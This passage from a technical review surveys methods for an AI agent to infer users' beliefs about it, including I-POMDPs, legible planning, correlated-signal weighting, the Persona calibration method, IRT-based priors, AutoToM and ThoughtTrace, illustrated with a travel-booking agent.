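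$$is_L = (s, m_{L-1})$$

$s$ is an ordinary state, and $m_{L-1}$ is a model of the other party, itself an I-POMDP one level down. The recursion ends at level 0, where a party has beliefs about the world but no model of anyone's mind. In the travel example, the levels look like this:

| Level | What the agent keeps track of |
|---|---|
| 0 | When the user's meeting ends |
| 1 | When the user thinks the meeting ends |
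| 2 | When the user thinks the agent thinks the meeting ends |

The agent needs only level 1 to track a user's belief about a plain fact, such as whether the agent has access to the account. It needs level 2 to recognise that a user has left out the time of a meeting because they assume the agent already knows it. It would need level 3 to recognise that a user is hiding their hesitation because they think the agent is reading it.

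Callaghan and colleagues give the update in a shortened form, which up to a scaling factor is

$$b(is^t) \propto \Omega(o^t \mid is^t)\sum_{is^{t-1}} b(is^{t-1})\,T(s^t, s^{t-1})\,P(b_H^t \mid b_H^{t-1}, a_H^{t-1})$$

This is the recursive filter again. The sum is the prediction, in which $T$ models how the world changes and the last term models how the human's beliefs change. The correction is $\Omega$, the probability of what the agent observes.

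The nesting means that exact solutions take a great deal of computation. Suppose there are only two possible facts, such as a meeting ending at noon or at three, and everyone rounds their probabilities to the nearest tenth. A level-0 party can then have 11 beliefs. A level-1 party has to consider each fact paired with each of those beliefs, which makes 22 combinations, and there are about 44 million ways to spread probability over them in tenths. A level-2 agent has to consider each fact paired with each of those 44 million beliefs, or about 89 million combinations. To solve the I-POMDP, it would also have to work out the best action for every possible way of spreading its own probability over those combinations.

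Some researchers approximate the I-POMDP's solution by sampling. Callaghan and colleagues use the I-POMDP only to track beliefs, with a short list of candidate models of the human. They choose the agent's remarks by a simpler rule, without solving the I-POMDP.

### A learner that tracks its teacher

In their experiment, a person teaches the learner to sort cards into two bins. The cards differ in colour, fill, number and shape, with three values for each. A rule picks one feature and assigns one of its values to each bin, for example red to bin 1 and blue to bin 2. Cards with the third value, here green, can go in either bin. There are 24 possible rules. The teacher places a card, the learner comments on what it currently thinks, and they repeat this until the teacher decides that the learner knows the rule. If the teacher is wrong, the session continues.

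Callaghan and colleagues consider two ways a teacher's picture of the learner might be distorted. One is the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge how probable something is by how similar it is to what they have in mind. A teacher with the red and blue rule would keep placing red and blue cards, which seem typical of the rule, and neglect the cards that would show the learner that shape doesn't matter. In the model, a card seems more informative to the teacher the more it resembles the rule, and a parameter $\beta$ sets the strength of this effect.

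Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and expect evidence that fits one's existing beliefs. It affects how the teacher interprets the learner's remarks, whereas the representativeness heuristic affects what the teacher thinks the learner infers from the cards. A travel agent's user could have the same bias. If they are sure that the agent has access, they might take "I found no company rates" to mean that the company has none for Lisbon.

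The learner detects such a teacher by checking which candidate model predicts the cards the teacher places. It also measures the gap between what it believes about the rule and what the teacher seems to think it believes. If the expected gap exceeds a threshold, the learner points it out by saying what the teacher seems to want it to know and what is still possible. Otherwise it only mentions something it is unsure about.

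With simulated teachers, the learner found the right rule. Sessions with an unbiased teacher were short, while those with a biased one were still running at step 31. With the unbiased teacher, the learner mistakenly remarked that the teacher seemed to want it to know that bin 1 was for squiggles, when the rule put diamonds there. It still settled on the right model of the teacher, so a filter can recover from a wrong guess about what someone is thinking, though the user may already have heard the guess.

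For the study with real teachers, the researchers recruited 35 people and analysed data from 30, excluding three who hadn't understood the task and two for whom the interface had failed. Each person taught three learners, in varying order, and could earn an extra dollar by stopping as soon as the learner knew the rule. The two comparison learners had no model of the teacher. To keep the amount of information similar, they sometimes mentioned two things they were unsure about, one whenever the second-order model would have triggered a two-part remark and the other at random.

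| What the researchers measured | Result for the second-order learner |
|---|---|
| Informativeness of the next card after a two-part remark | Higher than with either comparison learner (p < 0.003 for both) |
| Informativeness of the next card after a one-part remark | Clearly higher only than with the random learner (p < 0.0006) |
| Rated usefulness of the remarks | 3.62, against 3.14 for each of the others |
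| Cards placed before successfully ending the session | Somewhat fewer, but the overall difference was only marginal (p < 0.082) |
| Failed attempts to end the session | Somewhat fewer, also marginal (p < 0.100) |
| Extra cards after the learner knew the rule, thinking time, session time | No significant difference |
| Teachers' confidence, relevance of the remarks, pleasantness | No significant difference |

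A card's informativeness is how much it could teach the learner, as a share of what the best available card could teach. The result for two-part remarks is the clearest evidence that the second-order estimate helped, because the comparison learner with the same timing also made two statements but couldn't mention what the teacher seemed to think.

The result for one-part remarks is harder to interpret. All three learners made the same kind of remark, so Callaghan and colleagues attribute the difference to timing. But the second-order learner needs several cards before it detects a bias, so its one-part remarks tend to come early, when more of the remaining cards are informative. The researchers corrected for a similar imbalance in the results for two-part remarks, but they don't describe a correction for one-part remarks.

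Teachers who tried to end a session rated their confidence that the learner knew the rule, which is close to what the learner was estimating. The researchers didn't compare these ratings with the learner's estimates. Doing so would show whether the filter had tracked the teachers' beliefs or had just prompted them to choose better cards.

### Learning what people expect to see

The candidate models in the card task came from psychology and were written by hand. Parekh and colleagues instead learned the candidates from data, using a network that sorts a robot's movements into a few patterns. The network takes a short record of the robot's and a human's movements and compresses it into a code of $d$ numbers, each with only $L$ possible values. With three numbers and two possible values for each, the code can distinguish just $2^3 = 8$ patterns. A second part of the network predicts the robot's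 next moves from the code and the current positions. During training, it also has to reconstruct moves that were in the original record, so that each code comes to represent a distinct kind of behaviour, such as merging left.

With eight patterns, a filter would need to track only eight probabilities. But the network learns from what the robot actually did and has no separate way to represent a false belief. If two people watch the same drive and make the same moves, it predicts the same expectation for both, even if one has misunderstood the robot. The candidate models of Callaghan and colleagues can represent that difference if someone has thought of the misunderstanding in advance.

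The learned patterns also don't always match people's. On the obstacle course, one code led the network to predict that the robot would head for the goal at the bottom right, while participants sometimes expected it to go to the bottom left. Parekh and colleagues suggest giving the network some information about the kinds of behaviour people expect.

### Acting so that the prediction comes out right

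An agent that can predict what users will conclude from its actions can choose actions that lead them to the right conclusion. Legible planning does this for goals. Persiani and Hellström, in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, call a plan legible if an observer who sees it would assign most of the probability to the agent's true goal. They treat the observer as someone who expects efficient behaviour. For each possible goal $g$, they compare the cheapest plan that reaches it with the cheapest plan that reaches it and includes the actions seen so far, $\pi$:

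$$R(\pi, g) = \frac{\text{cost of the best plan for } g}{\text{cost of the best plan for } g \text{ that includes } \pi}, \qquad P(\pi \mid g) \propto e^{R(\pi, g)/\tau}$$

$R$ is 1 if the actions are on the way to $g$, and it gets lower the more of a detour they would be. A smaller $\tau$ makes the observer more sensitive to detours.

Suppose the user sees the travel agent search for overnight connections. This search is part of the best plan for finding the lowest price, so $R = 1$ for that aim. If the aim were a short journey, the search would lengthen the plan from four steps to five, so $R = 0.8$. With $\tau = 0.1$, a user who first thought the two aims equally likely should now think the lowest price is about seven times as likely to be the aim as a short journey.

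The calculation has to use the user's model of the agent's task. In one example, a robot searches a building for people while a commander follows it on a map that doesn't show obstacles. The robot drives over some obstacles to stay clear of rooms it isn't heading for. This route isn't the most efficient, but on the commander's map it fits only one destination.

Persiani and Hellström tested the method on 90 problems from nine planning domains. They generated up to 200 plans for each problem and picked the most legible, with or without a penalty for long plans. The table compares these plans with the most efficient ones when simulated observers saw every action.

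| Domain | Legibility score, no penalty | Plan length, no penalty | Legibility score, small penalty | Plan length, small penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen tasks | ×1.43 | ×1.26 | ×1.16 | ×1.11 |
| Logistics | ×3.08 | ×3.21 | ×1.43 | ×1.17 |
| Stacking blocks | ×2.44 | ×6.24 | ×1.24 | ×2.54 |
| Intrusion detection | ×1.00 | ×1.00 | ×1.00 | ×1.00 |

In the blocks and logistics domains, the planner could raise the score by repeating loops of actions, and without a penalty some plans became several times longer than necessary. A human observer would probably find these loops baffling, but no people took part in the tests.

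Yu and colleagues tested legible behaviour with people by training AI players to make their goals as easy to recognise as possible. Participants generally found it hard to infer an AI player's goal from its moves, but they were more accurate when the training had used a model of how people really move instead of assuming that people always take the best route.

Legible planning uses only the prediction step of the filter. Persiani and Hellström present it as an advantage that the commander doesn't have to tell the robot anything. But if the commander has meanwhile received a map that shows the obstacles, the robot's inefficient route over them may look like a fault. The robot will keep assuming that its goal is clear unless it observes how the commander responds.

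## How can signals of different reliability be combined for one user?

Likelihood ratios give reliable signals more weight than unreliable ones, so the agent could combine signals by multiplying their ratios. But this is correct only if the signals are independent, meaning that among users with the same belief, those who give one signal are no more likely to give the other. Signals that follow the same mistake by the agent are rarely independent.

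Suppose the travel agent quotes a public fare, and the user sighs, asks about the company rate and then picks a different flight. Each reaction is four times as likely from a user who thinks the agent can open the company account as from one who doesn't. If the reactions were independent given the user's belief, they would favour "thinks it can" by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1. If anyone who sighed was certain to do the other two things, the question and the correction would add nothing, and the ratio would stay at 4 to 1. Starting from even odds, the agent would put the probability that the user thinks it can open the account at 0.98 in the first case and 0.80 in the second.

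A better estimate comes from modelling the shared cause, which here is that the fare bothered the user. Let $p_m$ be the probability that the fare bothers a user with belief $m$, $h$ the probability of each reaction from a user who is bothered, and $f$ the probability of each from one who isn't. Then

$$P(n \text{ reactions} \mid m) = p_m h^n + (1-p_m) f^n$$

In the table, the fare bothers 90% of users who think the agent can open the account and 10% of those who don't, with $h = 0.7$ and $f = 0.1$. These numbers are made up, but they give a single reaction the same ratio of 4 as in the example.

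| Reactions to one mistake | Ratio if independent | Ratio with a shared cause | Ratio if redundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 7.6 | 4 |
| 3 | 64 | 8.8 | 4 |

When the reactions share a cause, the ratio can't exceed 9 however many there are, because more reactions make the agent surer that the fare bothered the user, and that is only nine times as likely under one belief as under the other. Missing reactions also count as evidence. If the user sighs but then asks nothing and changes nothing, the ratio is about 0.8, which is slight evidence for "thinks it can't".

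A cruder remedy is to discount repeated signals by giving full weight to one reaction and raising the ratios of the others to a power below 1. With a power of 0.3, the three reactions give $4 \times 4^{0.3} \times 4^{0.3} \approx 9.2$, close to the result of the full model. The right power depends on how strongly the reactions are correlated, so a designer would have to estimate it from sessions in which the users' beliefs are known. Reactions to different mistakes can also have a common cause. For example, a user who is late for a train may sigh at everything the agent does that morning.

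### Beliefs the agent didn't list

The agent can't infer a belief that isn't among its hypotheses, even if it weights every signal perfectly. Suppose it considers only "thinks I can open the account" and "thinks I can't", and the user writes, "Has Marta approved it yet?" This user believes that Marta, a colleague at the travel desk, reviews the agent's bookings. The agent could add a "none of these" hypothesis with some prior probability.

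It is hard to say how likely a message is if the user believes something else, because nobody knows how a user with an unknown belief would behave. One workable approach is to sort messages into broad kinds and give each kind a probability under each belief. For example, a message about something the agent doesn't recognise might have a probability of 0.02 if the user thinks the agent can open the account, 0.01 if they think it can't, and 0.20 if they believe something else.

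| Hypothesis | Prior | After the message about Marta | Same, without "none of these" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks it can | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Thinks it can't | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| None of these | 0.10 | 0.60 | – |

Without the extra hypothesis, "none of these", the agent would lean towards "thinks it can" because of a message that has little to do with access. With it, the agent has reason to look for another explanation before correcting anyone. The agent shouldn't give every kind of message a high likelihood under "none of these", though, because that hypothesis would then beat the specific beliefs even when one of them is right.

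*Behavior Latticing* similarly suggests guarding against overinterpreting users by estimating uncertainty or letting a model abstain from interpreting some observations. It calls the techniques for doing this an open technical challenge.

### Calibrating to one person

People also express the same belief differently. For example, one user says "I'm fairly sure" when certain, and another says it when guessing. *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2025) presents a method called Persona that learns such differences while a person and an AI assistant exchange arguments.

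Persona keeps a probability for each possible state of affairs $m$, where each state settles every fact under discussion. When either side puts forward an argument $A$, the method takes the probability $p(A)$ that the person gives the argument and rescales its estimate to match:

$$P_{\text{new}}(m) = \begin{cases} p(A)\,\dfrac{P_{\text{old}}(m)}{\sum_{m' \models A} P_{\text{old}}(m')} & \text{if } A \text{ holds in } m \\[2ex] (1-p(A))\,\dfrac{P_{\text{old}}(m)}{\sum_{m' \not\models A} P_{\text{old}}(m')} & \text{if it doesn't} \end{cases}$$

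The sums run over the states in which the argument holds ($\models$) and those in which it doesn't ($\not\models$). The paper's example has eight equally likely states, and the assistant's argument holds in two of them. If the person gives the argument a probability of 0.67, the probability of each of those two states rises from 0.125 to 0.335, and the probability of each of the other six falls to 0.055.

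The person doesn't report $p(A)$ directly. They report a confidence $\sigma$, which Persona relates to the probability by a weighting function with two parameters:

$$\sigma(A) = \begin{cases} s + (1-s)\,(2p(A)-1)^r & \text{if } p(A) > 0.5 \\ s - s\,(1-2p(A))^r & \text{if } p(A) \le 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The parameter $s$ is the confidence someone reports when they think an argument is equally likely to be right or wrong, and $r$ controls how tightly their reports cluster around $s$. The idea comes from prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, in which people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Inverting the function converts a reported confidence into a probability. The table gives the results for four people who all report "high" confidence, which counts as 0.7.

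| $s$ | $r$ | Probability behind a rating of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.91 |
| 0.7 | any | 0.50 |

The agent needs to know a user's habits to interpret their ratings. For example, a user might say "high" whenever they can't decide. Similarly, an eight-second pause means different things from fast and slow users.

Tang and colleagues recruited 200 people and analysed data from 184. An assistant called Blitzcrank argued about whether a fictional venue, Luminara Gardens, would suit a company team-building event. In each of up to five rounds, participants rated their confidence in its argument, picked one of three counterarguments, and ranked four perspectives on the venue. The researchers fitted Persona to each person by testing 72 combinations of $s$ and $r$ and keeping the one whose rankings best matched the person's own in the rounds so far. They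 then checked how well it predicted that person's next ranking.

The experiments compared Persona with a generic version, which fitted one pair of parameters to everybody, and an unweighted version, which used ratings without adjusting them. They also tested two older methods by Hunter. The table gives p-values for the hypothesis that Persona predicts the rankings better.

| Persona against | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
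|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic version | 0.043 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.640 |
| Unweighted version | 0.047 | 0.003 | 0.047 | 0.426 |
| Hunter's first method | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.006 |
| Hunter's second method | <0.001 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.001 |

Personal calibration helped in rounds 2 to 4 but showed no clear benefit in round 5, when Persona had the most data about each person. The tests appear to be one-sided, because in the paper's other tables the p-values for opposite hypotheses add up to one. If so, the p-value of 0.640 in round 5 means that the generic version did slightly better on average, and the three p-values between 0.04 and 0.05 would not be significant in a two-sided test.

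A second comparison used the methods to estimate how strongly people believed individual arguments. The generic version, which corrects everyone's ratings in the same way, did worse than both Persona (p = 0.002) and the unweighted version, which doesn't correct ratings (p = 0.001). Persona did no better than the unweighted version (p = 0.569).

The measure of success is also fairly coarse. The paper concentrates on rank correlations above 0.75. With four items and no ties, a ranking exceeds 0.75 only if it is exactly right or has one adjacent pair swapped, and a random ranking has a one in six chance of doing so.

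### When a stated belief overwrites the evidence

Persona's rule treats a stated confidence differently from the signals in earlier sections. It sets the total probability of the states in which the argument holds to exactly $p(A)$, whatever the total was before. Earlier evidence then affects only how that total is divided among those states.

Suppose a travel agent used this rule for the statement "the agent can open the company account". After twenty messages, it estimates a 0.95 probability that the user believes the statement. The user then rates their confidence in it as "average", and the estimate drops to 0.50 if the user's ratings need no adjustment. An agent that treated the rating as one more signal would instead update the 0.95 estimate based on how often users who believe the statement, and users who don't, give that rating. If 20% of the first group and 30% of the second choose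 "average", the estimate falls only to 0.93.

Overwriting makes sense if people can report their beliefs accurately and the probabilities represent the user's degree of belief. But then the agent has no separate record of how sure it is about that degree of belief. A value of 0.50 could mean that the user is undecided, or that the agent doesn't know what the user thinks. An agent choosing whether to explain something needs to tell these two cases apart.

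The beliefs that Persona tracks are also about the venue, not Blitzcrank, though beliefs about the two can be hard to separate. *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2024) describes an earlier version with a single weighting parameter, in which people state how much they trust the assistant's argument. Someone might give a low rating because they know the venue is too small, or because they doubt that the assistant knows anything about venues. The method uses the rating to revise its estimate of what the person thinks of the venue in both cases, even though the second reason is about the assistant.

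A travel agent could still use personal parameters for its own signals. It can start from the average user's behavior so that it doesn't rely on only a handful of events. If the average user asks a question after 20% of unexpected actions, the agent can treat this as ten imaginary actions, two of which led to a question. If a user then stays silent after five real unexpected actions, their estimated rate is 2/15, or 13%. After 50 without a question, the estimate is 2/60, or 3%, and the agent has good reason to treat silence as normal for this user.

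### Priors from what people say they expect

Before it has seen any signals, the agent needs a prior. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, by Kelly and colleagues, shows how to build one from people's stated estimates. It uses item response theory, which education researchers developed to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of a test. The number of correct answers $x$ that person $i$ gives on problem set $j$ depends on the difference between the two:

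$$x_{i,j} = f(a_i - d_j)$$

Here $a_i$ is ability, $d_j$ is difficulty, and $f$ turns the difference into a score with some random variation. Kelly and colleagues applied the same equation to the scores people expect someone else to get. These expected scores can be used to estimate how able a person thinks an AI system is and how hard they think each set of problems is for it.

In one study, 203 participants each answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions. After every set, they estimated their own score and that of either an AI system or another person. A third of the participants never learned the true scores. On average, they put the AI's score 3.0 points above their own and another person's 0.8 points above. An AI travel agent that knows nothing else about a new user should therefore lean towards assuming that the user overrates it on factual questions.

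Participants who learned the true scores adjusted quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. At the end, they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above people who had done equally well. A prior of this kind therefore stays useful for some time, even when the user gets regular feedback.

A user's opinion of their own ability is less helpful. In the best-fitting model of how participants estimated other people's ability, they started from their own ability and added a difference, but in the best-fitting model for AI systems, their estimates were unrelated to their own ability. If a user feels confident about finding flights, the agent shouldn't infer that the user thinks the agent is good at it.

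The experiment used language models from January 2023 or earlier, which are now old, so the figure of 3.0 points may have changed. The experiment also measured expected accuracy rather than beliefs about access. To measure those beliefs with the same method, a designer could ask a sample of users how many of ten company bookings they expect the agent to complete.

### Letting a language model supply the numbers

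A designer can't run a survey for every belief that might matter. *AutoToM* uses a language model to propose possible mental states and judge the likelihoods. It discards implausible states before applying Bayes' rule. If the result is too uncertain, *AutoToM* adds another variable, such as the person's goal, or looks further back in time.

On five sets of test questions about characters in short scenarios, *AutoToM* scored 80.93% on average, compared with 63.39% for GPT-4o, the language model it was built on, when it answered directly. The gain was largest on questions with a long context, where *AutoToM* scored 75.50% and GPT-4o scored 44.00%. Newer language models may benefit less from this method.

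*AutoToM* reports two weaknesses that would matter to the travel agent. The language model sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses, and it can judge likelihoods badly when several hypotheses are similar, as "the agent needs no access" and "the agent has access" are. The method also prefers models of the person that lead to a confident answer. This is reasonable for a test question with one correct answer, but a user's behaviour may leave two beliefs equally likely, and the agent should then stay uncertain.

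Scores on theory of mind tests don't show that a language model can estimate what users believe about an agent. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 did about as well as adults on handwritten questions about nested beliefs, and better than adults at the sixth level. A different test from the same year gave a much less favourable result.

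In *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) asked GPT-4 to judge how a human observer would see a robot's behaviour, for example whether its plan would match the observer's expectations. They wrote 20 situations and put the same questions to 100 people, whose answers were similar to GPT-4's. When they added a sentence saying that the observer couldn't see the robot, which made "can't say" the right answer, GPT-4 got only one of the 20 right. When 20 people watched a video in which the robot was blurred beyond recognition, 75% of them chose "can't say".

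This test used GPT-4 from September 2023, and current models may well pass it. A designer should still run a similar test, because the travel agent faces the same problem whenever a notice is on the page but the user hasn't scrolled down to it. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) cites evidence that smaller language models can usually infer what others perceive but struggle to form and update beliefs about them, while larger ones update more consistently.

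*ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test with real users. While 1,058 people chatted with one of 20 language models, they privately noted why they sent each message and what they thought of each reply. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 then tried to infer these notes from the conversation. Another language model scored their guesses from 1 (no overlap) to 5 (same meaning), where 3 meant that a guess captured part of the note but missed its core. The average was 2.93 for people's reasons and 2.54 for their reactions, even though the models could usually see the user's next message when they guessed the reaction.

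These scores may understate what the models can do. A user can have several reasons for a message and write down only one, so a guess can be true and still score badly. Each model also had to give a single guess, while an agent could keep several and assign each a probability. But most of the notes were about the task or the quality of the reply, so the scores don't show how well the models would infer what users believe about a system's abilities or aims. *BASIS* (2026) tests a related ability, whether agents notice that a request rests on a false belief, but those beliefs are about the environment.

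For now, a language model seems most useful for suggesting hypotheses. When the "none of these" hypothesis becomes probable, the agent can ask the model what else the user might believe. Where there is enough observed behaviour, it is safer to take the likelihoods from that than from the model.

### When a question is worth the interruption

If the signals leave two beliefs about equally likely, the agent can ask. The answer is valuable only if it might change what the agent does. Let $d$ be something the agent could do, $U(d)$ its value to the user, $y$ a possible answer and $c$ the cost of the interruption. Asking is worthwhile if

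$$\sum_y P(y)\,\max_d E[U(d) \mid y] \;-\; \max_d E[U(d)] \;>\; c$$

The first term is the expected value if the agent hears the answer before acting, and the second is the expected value if it acts now.

The user who replaced the two-stop flight with a direct one thought either that the agent had the wrong aim or that it lacked information. Suppose the user loses 6 points if the agent acts on the wrong explanation and 1 point if it interrupts them to ask, and their answer indicates the right explanation 90% of the time.

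| Probability of the likelier explanation | Expected loss without asking | Expected loss after asking | Value of the answer | Worth asking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 | Yes |
| 0.70 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 | Yes |
| 0.80 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | No |
| 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | No |

In the last row, the agent is sure enough to keep its view even if the user's answer contradicted it, so asking would only waste the user's time. An agent that has counted the same evidence several times will often think it is in this position when it isn't, and will ask too rarely.

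An answer is worth more if it will be useful more than once. If the same explanation would guide five similar trips, the answer in the third row is worth 3.0, and the agent still interrupts the user only once. Timing also matters, because a question bothers the user less while they are waiting for a search to finish than while they are typing.

*ThoughtTrace* gives some idea of how much information people can add by reporting their thoughts. Three language models tried to predict each user's next message, and other models scored how similar the predictions were to the actual message, from 0 to 100. The average score was 21.6 when the models saw only the conversation and 30.6 when they also saw the user's private notes. The notes also revealed about 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, compared with 450 that showed in the messages. But these users were paid participants who wrote notes throughout,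 and Jin and colleagues warn that expecting to report a thought can sharpen or polarise it.

Specific questions such as "Did you expect me to know about your meeting?" probably work better than general ones. Researchers who study people's beliefs about AI also often ask about particular capacities, such as whether a system can remember things or have intentions, according to *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*.

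### Checking the estimate

A designer can't check the agent's estimates from conversation logs alone. O'Brien and colleagues note that it is often impossible to tell from a transcript how a user's mental model changed. A user who stops writing may have got what they wanted or given up. The designer therefore needs a measure of users' beliefs that doesn't depend on the signals the agent used.

The test suggested for the intervention model, pausing at random moments to ask people what the agent will do next, would also provide a check on the agent's combined estimate. People can answer without describing their mental model, and the agent can work out from its estimate what they should say. For example, if the agent thinks the user believes it can open the company account, it should expect the user to predict that it will log in. Pauses are most useful when different beliefs would lead to different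 predictions. Because the question can itself change what people believe, the designer should use a separate test group and shouldn't treat anything a person does after a pause as evidence of what they would have done without one.

The predictions can then show whether the agent's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that estimates of 0.80 are right about 80% of the time. Suppose the agent gives 200 estimates of about 0.98 and is right 180 times. Its accuracy is 0.90, and one likely reason for the overconfidence is that it multiplied the ratios of reactions that shared a cause.

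An agent can be well calibrated, however, without being able to tell users apart. If 60% of users think the agent has access, an agent that always answers 0.60 is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish the users who think so from those who don't. Scoring the agent by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what the user actually predicted rewards both calibration and telling users apart. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* uses this kind of score to evaluate models of people's estimates of an AI's results. Its model with a separate ability for each trivia topic gave people's actual estimates a geometric mean probability of 0.18, compared with 0.16 for a model with a single general ability and 0.08 for guessing evenly among the 13 possible scores.

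The last choice is which data to keep for testing. Kelly and colleagues held back each participant's final four problem sets, and Persona predicted later rounds from earlier ones by the same person. This is the right test for an agent that already knows its user, but it doesn't show how well the method would work for someone new, because the model has already learned from earlier data on the people it is tested on. To measure that, a designer has to leave some users out of the training data entirely, let the agent observe the first few events from each of them, and test it on their remaining events.
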